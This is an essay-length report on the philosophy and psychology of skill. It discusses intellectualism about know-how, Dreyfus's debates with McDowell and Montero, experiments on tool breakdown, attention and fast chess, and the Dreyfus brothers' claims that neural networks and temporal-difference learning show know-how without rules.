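Stanley tried to answer this by reading "could" strictly. The pupil could swim like that after lessons, but not in her present physical state, so she does not know the relevant fact. Glick (2015) presses the general difficulty in *Practical modes of presentation*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia credits him with a case that Stanley's answer does not cover. Mary is a skilled swimmer who has lost her memory of how to swim, though her body is unchanged. She watches a film of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but, like the pupil, she would still sink.

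Many intellectualists say instead that the pupil knows the right fact in the wrong way. A man who sees someone in a mirror may know that *that man's* coat is torn without realising that the coat is his own. He reaches for his sleeve only when he thinks, "My coat is torn." Similarly, the pupil knows the way of swimming as something she can point to, whereas the swimmer knows it under a practical mode of presentation, a way of thinking of it that disposes her to do it. Critics found this obscure. If thinking of swimming practically just means thinking of it the way someone who knows how to swim does, the account assumes the know-how it is supposed to explain. Glick concludes that practical modes cannot solve the problem.

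Carlotta Pavese tries to explain a practical mode by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations the machine can already carry out, called its primitive operations, and specifies how to combine them. For example, a machine that can add but not multiply can calculate 4 times 3 by starting from 0 and adding 4 three times. A machine that can only count up by one cannot follow those instructions until someone breaks each "add 4" into four steps of counting. Both programs yield 12, but each suits a machine with particular abilities. Similarly, representing swimming practically means representing it as a combination of movements you can already make. The pupil at the poolside has no such breakdown of swimming, and anyone who has one can swim.

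This removes much of the mystery, but it means that representing a task practically guarantees the ability to do it, whereas Stanley and Williamson had argued that a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play. Intellectualists who want to keep both claims can say, following Katherine Hawley, that the pianist would succeed in normal circumstances, in which she has arms. This reply works less well for a case that Cath takes from John Bengson and Marc Moffett, in which a mathematician knows how to find any digit of pi but would have to be superhuman to reach the 10^46th.

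The primitive operations are also a problem for intellectualism, because the machine can perform them without instructions. If people are like the machine in this respect, their knowledge of facts about swimming rests on abilities that are not themselves knowledge of facts, which Ryle could have accepted. Other critics object that the representations psychologists find controlling movement are not conceptual, and Pavese now allows for practical representations that contain no concepts. Stephens and Felix (2020), in *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How*, go further and call intellectualism implausible, because psychologists assign motor skills and facts that people can state to different kinds of memory.

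Pavese thinks the best reason to accept these complications comes from the link between know-how and intentional action, not from grammar. In an example of Hawley's, Susie can reliably annoy Joe, and she believes she does it by smoking. In fact Joe doesn't mind the smoke but is annoyed by her habit of tapping the packet. Susie has the ability to annoy Joe but doesn't know how to, apparently because she is wrong about how she does it. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, argues from similar cases that know-how requires being able to do something intentionally, which in turn requires a true belief about how to do it. Kieran Setiya objects that a man recovering from an injury can clench his fist intentionally without believing that it will work. Pavese replies that he must at least give it some chance of working. That may be true, but it is a weak kind of belief to base a theory of skill on.

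*Skill* (Stanley and Williamson 2017) comes surprisingly close to Dreyfus, who had objected that experts respond well to situations that no stored fact covers. Stanley and Williamson reply that the knowledge need not be stored in advance. They say that being skilled at something is being disposed to form the knowledge that guides each performance, often at the moment of acting. A basketball player knows that this defender will fall for a feint *now*, and she could not have learned this from a general formula. This answers the objection about new situations, but the disposition to form the right knowledge, which they identify with the skill, is not itself knowledge. They also deny that it is in general a further skill at acquiring knowledge, because that would start another regress. Dreyfus tried to explain why one player has the disposition and another lacks it by describing how experience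 changes the way situations look.

Ginet and Dreyfus both used the example of a doorknob. Dreyfus reported that he does not see the doorknob as a doorknob on his way out of a room, and Ginet reported that he does not formulate the fact that turning it opens the door. Ginet could accept everything Dreyfus said about the experience and still hold that Dreyfus turned the knob because he knew what it did. Knowledge that guides us unnoticed would feel the same as no knowledge, so we cannot settle the question by describing the experience. They disagree about whether anything in the person represents the knob and what it does. Even on this point, Dreyfus had conceded that learned patterns in the brain might count as representations in a very weak sense. But an intellectualist needs a stronger kind of representation, a state that is true or false of the door and that amounts to knowing a fact about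 it.

### McDowell and the "Myth of the Mental"

McDowell's disagreement with Dreyfus is about reason and does not depend on stored facts. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argued that the conceptual capacities we use in thinking are already at work when we see and hear. Dreyfus's 2005 address attacked this view as the Myth of the Mental. According to *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority*, Dreyfus wanted to make room for embodied skills that we share with higher animals and with infants who cannot yet speak. He pictured human experience as a building with absorbed coping on the ground floor and concepts upstairs.

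McDowell replied that Dreyfus had wrongly assumed he saw reason as detached from action. A concept in McDowell's sense can belong to a single situation and does not need a word. A review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a collection on the debate, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions a person who sees a shade of colour she has no name for. She can still remember the shade and reason about it.

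McDowell's example of action is a woman catching a Frisbee. She does not deliberate or think separately about her arm and fingers, but she is putting into effect the idea of catching *this*. A dog might make much the same leap, but the woman can say what she is doing, and she says it as the one doing it. McDowell adapts a line of Kant's to say that in action there must always be an "I do".

Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, admitted the misreading and changed his objection. According to Cheng's *Self, Action, and Passivity*, he had first contrasted coping with detached rule-following and now contrasted it with subjectivity. He accepted that a carpenter who notices that her hammer is too heavy for the job is using a concept suited to the situation. But he denied that she uses any such concept while the hammering goes well, or that even an implicit "I" is then doing the hammering.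 He quoted Sartre, who wrote that when he runs after a streetcar "there is no I". He also mentioned Homer's heroes at dinner, whose arms, in one translation, shoot out to the food.

Dreyfus's main argument is that people exercise capacities only on occasion, so the fact that a person can use concepts or reflect on herself does not show that these capacities are "operative" the rest of the time. McDowell does need to argue that they are. But Dreyfus was too hasty when he also wrote that capacities "can't pervade anything". Someone who knows English cannot hear a plain English sentence as mere noise. Her capacity to understand English shapes what she hears even though she is not doing anything with it.

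Dreyfus added that if an ego were always monitoring our coping, paying attention to what we are doing could not make us worse at it. McDowell can reply that being able to say what you are doing is different from monitoring it. Dreyfus had already partly conceded his most famous example of attention doing harm, the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who became unable to make easy throws. McDowell thought Knoblauch had tried to deliberately perform the small movements that make up a throw. Dreyfus found this convincing, but he still thought that ordinary monitoring, even noticing that things are going well, was enough to disrupt the flow.

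A distinction that White takes from Joseph Rouse removes some of the disagreement. People who call an action conceptual may mean that concepts are present in it and doing something, or that it makes sense to judge the action by standards of reason. Dreyfus's descriptions count only against the first claim. Dreyfus said that his way of going through a door can succeed or fail, and that he takes responsibility for it because he can break it off. If McDowell's claim is about standards, these statements give him most of what he needs. McDowell's word "operative" suggests that he wanted more, and to that extent they contradict each other, but it is hard to think of anything an expert could do that would show which of them is right.

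### Experts who think while they act

The third group of critics believes experts often think consciously while performing well. Ryle had anticipated this view by distinguishing drill from training. A trainer can drill a circus seal to perform a complicated trick without thinking, but a recruit trained to shoot or read a map judges his own performance and corrects his mistakes. Ryle said the recruit has acquired a skill and the seal only a habit.

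Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) against what she calls the just-do-it principle, that experts perform best when they do not plan, deliberate, monitor themselves or even try. She holds that experts performing at or near their best often do some of these things consciously, and that this does not generally harm their performance. She does not claim that they think all the time or about everything. She relies on performers' own accounts and on criticism of laboratory studies of attention.

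Montero defines an expert as someone who has practised deliberately for around ten years or more and still wants to improve. This excludes most drivers and people who are simply opening doors. She can therefore accept Dreyfus's everyday examples but deny that we can learn anything about ballet from them. People let walking become automatic because they already walk well enough, whereas a dancer who is still trying to improve has not reached that point.

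Dreyfus knew that chess grandmasters calculate, but he thought their calculation depended on an intuitive grasp of the position that was "arational", meaning that reasons play no part in it. In *Intuitions without concepts lose the game* (2011), Montero and the chess player Cory Evans argue that this intuition is itself rational. A master who sees at once that she should attack might see it because the enemy king is exposed, which is a reason for attacking. Dreyfus would say that she supplies the reason afterwards. He once heard a grandmaster say that, under extreme time pressure, his arm sometimes makes a move before he can take in the board. Montero and Evans suggest that perhaps the grandmaster had planned the move in advance or was speaking figuratively.

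Montero disputes Dreyfus's description of experts as well as his explanation of what they do. Dreyfus wrote that paying attention to what prompts a response generally makes an expert fall back to mere competence, but Montero denies this. He could reply that only thoughtless performance counts as coping at its best, but then he would be defining the best performances by the absence of thought. He also appealed to the idea of flow, but it doesn't clearly help him, because Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, the psychologist who popularized the term, held that flow only looks effortless and often involves disciplined mental activity.

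In *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016), Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain propose that automatic and deliberate control mesh. Automatic processes control most details of movement, while deliberate control handles strategy, such as what to aim for and what to watch. A driver may need very little deliberate control on an easy road. Coming down a mountain in the rain, she keeps judging the next bend and choosing a speed, while most of her hand and foot movements remain automatic. She thinks more because the driving is harder, and she is no less expert while she does so. Christensen and his colleagues thus accept much of Dreyfus's view of bodily movement. Montero is more willing than they are to accept that experts can attend to the movements themselves.

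The disagreement with Dreyfus is about when thought plays a part in skilled action. He held that consciousness is involved only once the brain, comparing the present performance with past ones, sends an alarm that something is going wrong. Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus have since allowed that experts can deliberate without losing their grasp of the situation, but still maintain that experts act without making decisions when things are proceeding normally. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain would still expect the driver on the mountain to be thinking about the next bend, even though she may have taken hundreds of wet bends and nothing has gone wrong on this one.

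## What experiments on people show about tools, attention and speed

Dreyfus and his critics argued mostly from examples, and they disagreed about what it is like to walk through a door or catch a Frisbee. Psychologists have run experiments on three claims that Dreyfus's description of absorbed coping depends on. The first is that people stop noticing a tool while it works and notice it again when it fails. The second is that experts do worse when they attend to their own movements. The third is that analysis adds little to an expert's first response, which Dreyfus implied when he said that a grandmaster can play at five to ten seconds a move with no serious loss of quality. All three claims could be true even if experts follow rules without noticing.

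### When a computer mouse goes wrong

*A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (Dotov, Nie and Chemero, 2010) used a video game to test Heidegger's account of breakdown. The researchers searched a psychology database in December 2009 and found no laboratory work on Heidegger.

Players used a mouse to move a pointer, and a dot on the screen ran away from the pointer like a sheep from a dog. They had to keep the dot near the middle of the screen while counting backwards by threes out loud. About half a minute into each one-minute trial, the pointer jumped around near its correct position for three seconds, then worked normally again. The researchers kept the disturbance mild enough for people to go on playing, because they wanted the tool to be troublesome but still usable.

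If Heidegger was right, players would attend to the game and not the mouse until the disturbance started. Then they would have to attend to the mouse as well, leaving less attention for counting. To test this, the researchers gave 13 students a single trial with a six-second disturbance. They excluded two who let the dot escape and two who stopped counting and forgot to start again. The other nine counted more slowly during the disturbance and recovered afterwards.

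So a faulty mouse takes up attention, but the players may not have been attending to the mouse itself. The dot had also become harder to control, and a player who stopped counting may have been concentrating on the dot. Dotov and colleagues admit that they tracked attention only indirectly. To rule out this explanation, they would have needed trials in which the mouse worked and the dot itself became harder to herd.

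A follow-up study, *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* (Dotov, Nie and colleagues, 2017), used a stronger disturbance and tested memory. The disturbance made players worse at the game but better at recalling features irrelevant to the task, and a second experiment gave the same results. This is better evidence than the counting, because people who are merely overloaded should remember fewer irrelevant features. But players may also have remembered more because, having lost control of the pointer, they had little to do except look around.

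The 2017 paper calls the disturbed mouse present-at-hand. But in Heidegger's terms, the mouse is unready-to-hand while a person is still struggling to play with it, though noticing irrelevant features is a step towards contemplation.

### Where attention goes when a tool breaks

The most direct test of whether attention moves to the tool comes from virtual reality research. In *Quantitative Measurement of Tool Embodiment for Virtual Reality Input Alternatives*, Alzayat, Hancock and Nacenta (2019) had 60 people in headsets use a virtual grabber to take lettered cubes from a shelf and spell words. The cubes and the grabber had coloured dots on them. Every two seconds one dot changed between red and green, and people pressed a button when they noticed a change. The grabber worked in half of the five-minute trials, but in the others it sometimes failed to pick up a cube or dropped one on the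 way.

For each trial the researchers calculated a locus of attention index (LAI):

LAI = (D_task − D_tool) / (D_task + D_tool)

D_task is the share of the 90 changes on the cubes that the person noticed, and D_tool is the share of the 60 changes on the grabber that they noticed. The index is 1 for someone who notices changes only on the cubes, −1 for someone who notices them only on the grabber, and 0 for someone who notices both at the same rate.

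The index averaged 0.65 when the grabber worked, which means people noticed changes on the cubes at almost five times the rate of changes on the grabber. When the grabber was faulty, the index averaged 0.46, which means less than three times the rate. Attention therefore moved towards the faulty tool, as Heidegger's account predicts, but most of it stayed on the task. People also noticed some changes on the grabber when it was working perfectly, but this does not show much about ordinary tools, because the researchers had told them to watch for the dots.

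Everyone saw the same virtual grabber, but a third of participants controlled it with a real grabber, a third with an ordinary game controller and a third with their own fingers. The index was highest for fingers (0.67), lower for the real grabber (0.56) and lowest for the controller (0.44). Only the difference between fingers and controller was statistically significant, so the results did not support the researchers' prediction that the real grabber would score higher than the controller. The researchers also expected a breakdown to shift attention more with some devices than with others, but found no sign of that.

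One result fits poorly with Dreyfus's account, on which a tool should recede further as its user gains skill. People completed more words in the second half of the session than in the first, but their average index fell from 0.61 to 0.50, meaning that they noticed the tool more even as they got better with it. A likely explanation is that by the second half everyone had used the grabber while it was faulty and had reason to watch it. If so, how far a tool recedes depends on the user's trust in it as well as on skill.

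### What the noise in a hand's movements shows

The researchers used the other experiment in the 2010 paper to support a bolder claim, that a working mouse becomes part of the same system as the person using it. Six students played the herding game six times each with a marker taped to one finger, and a motion tracker recorded the hand. The researchers analysed the irregularities in the hand's side-to-side acceleration.

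Irregular signals differ in how much their past matters. In white noise, such as the hiss of an untuned radio, each value is independent of the ones before. In 1/f noise, also called pink noise, the power at each frequency f is proportional to 1/f, so slow drifts are larger than quick jitters, and what happens now is correlated with what happened much earlier. Dotov and colleagues measured this with detrended fluctuation analysis, which works as follows:

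1. Add up the measurements one by one to get a running total.
2. Cut the running total into windows of n measurements, fit a straight line to each window, and calculate the typical distance F(n) between the running total and the lines.
3. Repeat this for windows of other lengths. If F(n) grows in proportion to n^α, then α is the scaling exponent.

Making the windows four times as long doubles F(n) for white noise, which has an exponent of 0.5, and quadruples it for 1/f noise, which has an exponent of 1. Exponents between 0.5 and 1 indicate weaker correlations over time than in 1/f noise.

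Some psychologists hold that 1/f noise distinguishes interaction-dominant systems from component-dominant ones. In a component-dominant system, each part has a fixed job and passes on its results, as on an assembly line. In an interaction-dominant system, the parts constantly change each other's behavior, so nobody can separate their contributions. Dotov and colleagues reasoned that if this noise appears where the hand meets the mouse, then hand and mouse belong to one system, and they took this to be what happens when a tool is ready-to-hand.

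The exponent was well above 0.5 before the disturbance, dropped during it, and rose again afterwards. The researchers had predicted that the 1/f pattern would disappear while the mouse misbehaved, but the exponent stayed slightly above 0.5. They argued that Heidegger treats unreadiness-to-hand as a deficient kind of readiness, so we should expect a partial drop. That is a fair reading of Heidegger, but it makes the prediction much easier to satisfy.

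Another, more ordinary explanation is that the disturbance consisted of random jumps, and a hand correcting for random jumps will probably move more randomly, whatever the player is experiencing. Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand make a similar objection in *Bee-ing In the World*. They argue that the movements of someone with a broken mouse make sense as attempts to fix it or find out what is wrong, so the person is still interacting with the mouse, but in a different way.

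They also ran an experiment in which ten students in virtual reality tried to track a flying "bee" with a marker at the centre of their view. The exponent for the tracking error averaged about 0.33 when the students could see and hear the bee, a little over 0.5 when they could only hear it, and 0.68 when the sound no longer revealed where it was. The exponent rose as tracking became impossible because people take longer to correct their errors when they can't see the target. This does not contradict the mouse experiment, which measured hand movement rather than error, but it means that a falling exponent is not a general sign that a person has lost touch with a task.

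A year after the original paper, Nie, Dotov and Chemero accepted that other researchers had produced 1/f-like noise from component-dominant systems. In *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality* (2011), they reanalysed the recordings from the same six students with a method they considered more decisive. This method, multifractal analysis, tests whether small and large fluctuations follow different exponents, whereas a single exponent treats them all alike. The spread of the exponents is the width of the spectrum, and in their view a wide spectrum is better evidence of interaction between parts.

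The average width fell from 0.236 before the disturbance to 0.202 during it, which fits their hypothesis. But it was still only 0.199 afterwards, when the mouse was working again. They had not predicted this and suggested that the disturbance had tired the players. If width measures readiness-to-hand, the mouse stayed unready-to-hand for the rest of the trial. But the single exponent had recovered by then, as had the students' counting rate in the other experiment, so at least one of these measures must be tracking something other than readiness-to-hand.

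Larger studies have since shown that the multifractal pattern is real, but they have not shown what it means. Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues (2022), in *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity*, had 74 students play a version of the herding game, 38 with a mouse and 36 by moving a gloved hand across the table. They compared each recording with 40 artificial copies that had the same simple correlations but no interactions between fast and slow fluctuations. About 97 per cent of the recordings differed from their copies in the way the theory requires. The multifractal spectrum was wider with the mouse than with the hand, though the two groups scored equally well.

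Pratviel and colleagues concluded that a mouse and its user form a richer, extended system. But they put the sensor inside the mouse for one group and on a glove for the other, and a mouse sliding on a table moves differently from a hand. They also never disturbed the mouse. Their ranking of the mouse above the hand is hard to reconcile with the results of Alzayat and colleagues, whose index was highest when people used their fingers. The two teams probably did not both measure how completely a tool becomes part of its user.

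A handwriting study suggests a simpler interpretation, that the multifractal spectrum reflects how practised a movement is. Ramos and Miranda (2026), in *Multifractality of human upper-limb velocity tracks motor optimization via hand dominance experiment*, recorded right- and left-handed people writing with each hand. Using three features of the spectrum, a statistical model distinguished the dominant hand from the other with an accuracy score (AUC) of up to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both hands did the same task and differed only in practice. A jumping pointer forces people into unpractised movements, which could narrow the spectrum without any change in what is part of the person.

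The experiment in *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* (Favela, Amon and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to Polanyi's example of the stick. Students stood in front of a doorway, which the researchers set to widths from 40 to 75 centimetres, and judged whether they could walk through it without turning their shoulders. They did this by sight, blindfolded with a wooden rod, and blindfolded with a handheld device that vibrates more strongly as surfaces get nearer. The method section lists 27 participants, but the abstract lists 19. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that judgements were about as accurate with the tools as by sight, though people felt less confident when using the tools.

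Movements with both tools showed 1/f-like scaling, and Favela and colleagues report that the scaling did not vary with the width of the doorway, the person's answer or the order of the trials. They take its stability over trials as a sign that people incorporate a new tool readily. But none of the students had experience with such aids, and Polanyi argued that a stick feels different to a beginner and to a practised user. The scaling may have stayed the same because it is insensitive to that difference. The experiment included no trials in which the rod failed, so it can't show which interpretation is right.

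Correlated noise therefore gives some evidence about how people are controlling a movement. Inferring from this that person and tool form a single system depends on a disputed theory, and no independent evidence supports the further inference about what the person experiences. The evidence is stronger for the simpler part of Heidegger's claim, that when a tool goes wrong, people give it more of their attention and have less left for other things.

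### Golfers and footballers who watch themselves

Dreyfus thought that experts perform worse, at least for a while, when they attend to their own performance. The best-known experiments supporting him are in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002), which tested about twenty people in each of two studies.

In one experiment, experienced golfers sometimes putted while listening to a series of tones and calling out when they heard a particular one, which drew their attention away from putting. At other times they attended to the swing and said "stop" when the club finished its follow-through. They putted more accurately when they were listening for tones.

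In the other study, novice and experienced footballers dribbled a ball through a slalom of cones. They either listened for a word or, when a tone sounded, reported which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Experienced players dribbled faster when listening for the word, but only with the right foot, their better foot. With the left foot they did better when monitoring the foot, and so did novices with either foot. This is close to what Dreyfus would predict, since attending to a movement hindered experienced players when they had mastered it but helped the same players when they had not.

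Gray (2004), in *Attending to the Execution of a Complex Sensorimotor Skill*, also found that skilled baseball batters in a simulator hit worse when they had to judge which way the bat was moving when a tone sounded, but not when they had to judge the tone's pitch. Beilock, Bertenthal and colleagues (2004), in *Haste Does Not Always Make Waste*, found that skilled golfers putted better when told to putt as quickly as they could than when told to be accurate, while novices putted better when told to be accurate.

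The usual explanation is that practice joins the steps of a movement into a routine that runs without attention, and that monitoring the movement breaks the routine up again. Polanyi's example of the pianist fits this explanation. The explanation does not require the routine to be free of rules, because a routine made of rules that the player has learned to apply automatically would be just as easy to disrupt.

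Montero objects that these conditions are too unlike real performance. A footballer has no reason to track which side of her foot last touched the ball, so the instruction may harm her play by making her attend to something useless. Little is at stake in a laboratory putt, and a player who needs only half her attention for an easy task can also attend to tones. The experienced players were students, and many of them probably fell short of Montero's definition of an expert.

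The objection about useless instructions is a good one, but it doesn't fully explain why the same odd instruction helped footballers when they used their left feet. Montero can fairly say that the experiments compare two artificial ways of dividing attention, and that an expert would choose neither. The experiments also don't test the kind of thought that Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain have in mind. A golfer who studies the slope of the green before putting is thinking about the shot, and the experiments didn't show that this does harm.

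Later work gives more reason for caution. Many related studies compare people who focus on their body, such as their arms during a swing, with people who focus on the effect, such as the motion of the club. Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning*, pooled these studies and found that focusing on the effect improved immediate performance by about 0.26 standard deviations. McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, reanalysed the data to allow for the fact that researchers and journals tend to publish positive results. Their estimate for immediate performance was 0.01 standard deviations, although the effects varied widely between studies.

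The reanalysis does not overturn the experiments on golfers and footballers, because many of the people in the studies it covered were learners, and focusing on the club is different from being distracted by a tone. But those experiments are small, and in the same field an effect supported by much more evidence shrank almost to zero when it was re-examined. I accept that some kinds of self-monitoring disrupt some brief, well-practised movements. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that experts do best when they are not thinking about what they are doing.

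### Chess at a few seconds a move

Dreyfus supported his claim about fast chess with an experiment that he and his brother describe in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own, and the brothers concluded that he had played well with his analytical mind almost fully occupied.

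This evidence comes from one player, whose opponent was also playing at five seconds a move. In *Working Memory in Chess* (1996), Robbins, Anderson and colleagues tested the idea more systematically by asking players of different strengths to find good moves while doing a second task. Repeating a word made no difference, but generating random letters, which demands constant attention, made strong and weak players alike much worse. If experts relied on intuition and only weaker players on analysis, the strong players should have coped better.

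Research on speed began with a result that favoured intuition. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, looked at exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. His results corresponded to a rating about 100 points below his usual one. In the Elo system that chess players use, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

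1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, so the ordinary Kasparov would have beaten the hurried one by roughly 64 to 36 over a hundred games. Gobet and Simon considered this a small loss and concluded that recognising patterns matters much more than looking ahead. But a player who shares three minutes among six boards still has thirty seconds for each, several times what Dreyfus allowed.

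Blitz chess is a better test of Dreyfus's view. Each player has five minutes for the whole game, or seven and a half seconds a move over forty moves. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that results in blitz tournaments accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. Whatever makes someone good at slow chess must therefore be largely available at high speed. This is the best evidence for Dreyfus's view, but it only measures how players compare with one another. Their ranking could stay the same even if everyone played worse in a hurry.

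In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to count the blunders of 23 grandmasters in hundreds of games. The same players made substantially more blunders, and larger ones, in rapid games than in slow ones. Blitz, at five to ten seconds a move, is much faster than rapid chess, so it presumably harms play even more. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Chess Skill*, Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) found that the stronger player wins less reliably as games get faster, both on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. This suggests that strong players benefit from extra time at least as much as weak ones do.

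Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, examined what deliberation adds to a single decision. Players thought aloud about chess problems, and a program compared the first move each player mentioned with the move they finally chose. After deliberating, both experts and weaker players chose better moves than the ones they first mentioned, on easy and hard problems. The problems were tactical positions with one clearly best move, which reward calculation more than quiet positions do.

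Dreyfus's figure of five to ten seconds is therefore too optimistic if "no serious loss" means that the moves are nearly as good. Dreyfus is still right that strong players can find respectable moves very fast, and that this ability makes up a large part of their skill. His opponents in AI could accept this, and one of them, Simon, thought that recognition was central to expertise.

In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy (2009) criticise both Dreyfus and Simon. They find little evidence that people pass through the Dreyfus brothers' stages, and object that Dreyfus describes intuition as grasping a chess position whole without explaining how anyone does it. Simon explained intuition by small groups of pieces that players learn to recognise, but this leaves out the sense of a whole position that players report. Gobet and Chassy propose that masters also store larger patterns, called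 templates, which have a fixed core and open slots for details that vary. Recognising a template immediately brings plausible moves and plans to mind. When the player looks ahead, she also recognises patterns in each position she imagines, so intuition and analysis support each other.

On this theory, a grandmaster could seem to see the right move directly because a stored pattern has brought it to mind. This leaves the old disagreement over whether a link from a pattern to a move counts as a rule. Timing the moves cannot settle it, because a player who responds to the position without any rule and a player who unconsciously applies one of many thousands of learned links might both move within five seconds.

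## The case that trained networks have know-how without rules

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus once explained expertise in much the same way as Simon. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they guessed that an expert's brain stores many remembered situations and somehow finds the one most like the present. In *System 0* (2014), Stuart Dreyfus recalls that they dropped this idea in the 1988 paperback because they had since learned about neural networks. A network could respond sensibly to a new situation without storing old ones separately or being given any rules. In 2000 the publisher reprinted the 1986 text by mistake, so for ten years people who bought the book new got the abandoned theory.

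### Intelligence without a theory

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) tells the history of AI as a contest between two research programmes. One tried to describe the world in symbols and rules. The other began with Frank Rosenblatt, who in the 1950s built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns. Rosenblatt thought it was easier to build a machine that learns and then study its behaviour than to specify intelligent behaviour first and design a machine to produce it. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons need an impractically large number of components for some simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even. The proofs did not apply to networks with more layers, but most researchers concluded that networks had no future, and interest revived only in the 1980s.

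The brothers thought this revival could settle an old question in philosophy. Most philosophers since Socrates had assumed that understanding a domain means having a theory of it. The brothers used "theory" to mean a set of principles relating elements that anyone can identify without knowing the context, such as the point values of chess pieces. Heidegger and the later Wittgenstein denied that understanding everyday life requires such a theory. The brothers wrote that networks with several layers, if they fulfilled their promise, might show that Heidegger and Wittgenstein were right, and that people, like the networks, could act intelligently without a theory of the world.

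On this view, people instead have know-how, which the brothers defined as "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases". A child who plays with water and blocks every day for years may learn how typical liquids and solids behave and how to deal with them, without acquiring any principles of physics, even unconscious ones. That would explain why AI researchers had found it so hard to write those principles down.

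The brothers qualified this by doubting whether a network without a human body would generalise as people do. Their argument also has a gap, because a network that is given no theory might still form one during training. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) treated it as established that networks behave intelligently without applying any theory that an observer could find in them. Four years earlier they had called the results of searching networks for such theories "equivocal", which was closer to the evidence.

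### How a network learns without storing examples

Hubert Dreyfus returned to networks in 2002 and wrote that they share "crucial structural features" of the intentional arc, the loop through which past experience changes how a situation looks. He meant networks whose trainer supplies the right output for each input. Each example changes the strengths of the connections, and similar inputs then tend to produce similar outputs.

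A toy network for deciding whether to drill a pilot hole shows how this works. Its three inputs are whether the board is hardwood, whether the nail goes near the end, and whether the nail is thick. Its output is the sum of the weights of the inputs that are true, and an output above 0.5 means "drill". After each example, the training program subtracts the output from the right answer and adds half the difference to the weight of each input that was true. The first example is a hardwood board with a nail near the end, the second is a hardwood board with a thick nail in the middle, and the right answer for both is 1.

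| | Hardwood | Near the end | Thick nail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first board | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the second board | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The next board is softwood, with a thick nail near the end. No earlier board had this combination, but the network's output is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so it recommends drilling. It does this without looking up either of the earlier boards. Both of them affected the weight for hardwood, and the network has no separate record of what it learned from each.

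Dreyfus valued this because the network does not have to search its memory for a similar situation. Such a search would lead to a regress like the one he found in Minsky's frames. He overstated the point a little when he wrote that a network could not retrieve any specific memories. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can recite some passages from their training text word for word.

A network that stores no examples can still have a rule. Anyone can read the last line of the table as one: add 0.75 for hardwood, 0.5 for a nail near the end and 0.25 for a thick nail, and drill if the total is nearer to 1 than to 0. The weights represent this rule and produce the output, so the toy network follows it in the sense defined at the start of this report. Networks with billions of weights are much harder to read, but Dreyfus's description of how they learn also applies to the toy network,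 so that description alone cannot show that the larger networks have no rules.

He also noticed that in more brain-like networks, the hidden units, which lie between input and output, would already be active when a new input arrived. The response would then depend on what had come before, much as an expert approaches a situation with expectations. Something comparable happens in language models, where the same question can get a different answer later in a conversation. The model keeps numbers computed from every earlier word and uses them to process each new one. A chatbot therefore does look things up in the current conversation, even if its training examples affect its answers only through the weights.

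### Learning from success and failure

A trainer who supplies the right answer every time is a poor model of how people learn to drive or catch a ball. Hubert Dreyfus mentioned that researchers were working on networks that learn from the results of their own actions. His brother, who had spent his career on the mathematics of decisions, thought this research explained expertise.

The difficulty is that a player who loses a long game does not know which move was to blame. Stuart Dreyfus (2010), in *Neuroscience and operations research*, describes a solution with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. After each action, the learning procedure calculates the temporal difference error:

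δ = r + V(new) − V(old)

Here r is any immediate reward, and V is the critic's estimate for the situation before or after the action. Suppose the reward is 1 for winning a game of backgammon and 0 for everything else. The critic's estimate of the chance of winning is 0.5 before a move and 0.6 after it, so δ is 0.1. The procedure raises the estimate for the earlier position and makes the actor more likely to choose that move there again. If δ is negative, it does the opposite. The learner can therefore improve before the game ends.

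This learning is "model-free" because the learner never works out how one situation leads to another. An outfielder who learned this way would run to the right place without calculating where the ball will land. In 1994 Gerald Tesauro reported that a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, had used temporal differences to learn from games against itself and played about as well as the world's best players. Two years earlier, the Dreyfus brothers had accepted that networks might become expert in isolated domains such as chess, where human needs and social life hardly matter. But TD-Gammon chose each move by comparing the network's estimates of the positions that the legal moves led to, whereas Stuart Dreyfus's expert does not compare alternatives.

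In the 2014 chapter he argues that the human brain learns skills by a similar method, with dopamine supplying the reward signal. He calls the brain areas responsible System 0, to distinguish them from the memory of facts and events. His evidence includes people with severe amnesia who learned to read mirror-reversed text, though they could not remember the practice sessions. When people spent 15 weeks learning a simplified form of Japanese chess, brain scans showed increasing activity in System 0 areas when they chose moves quickly.

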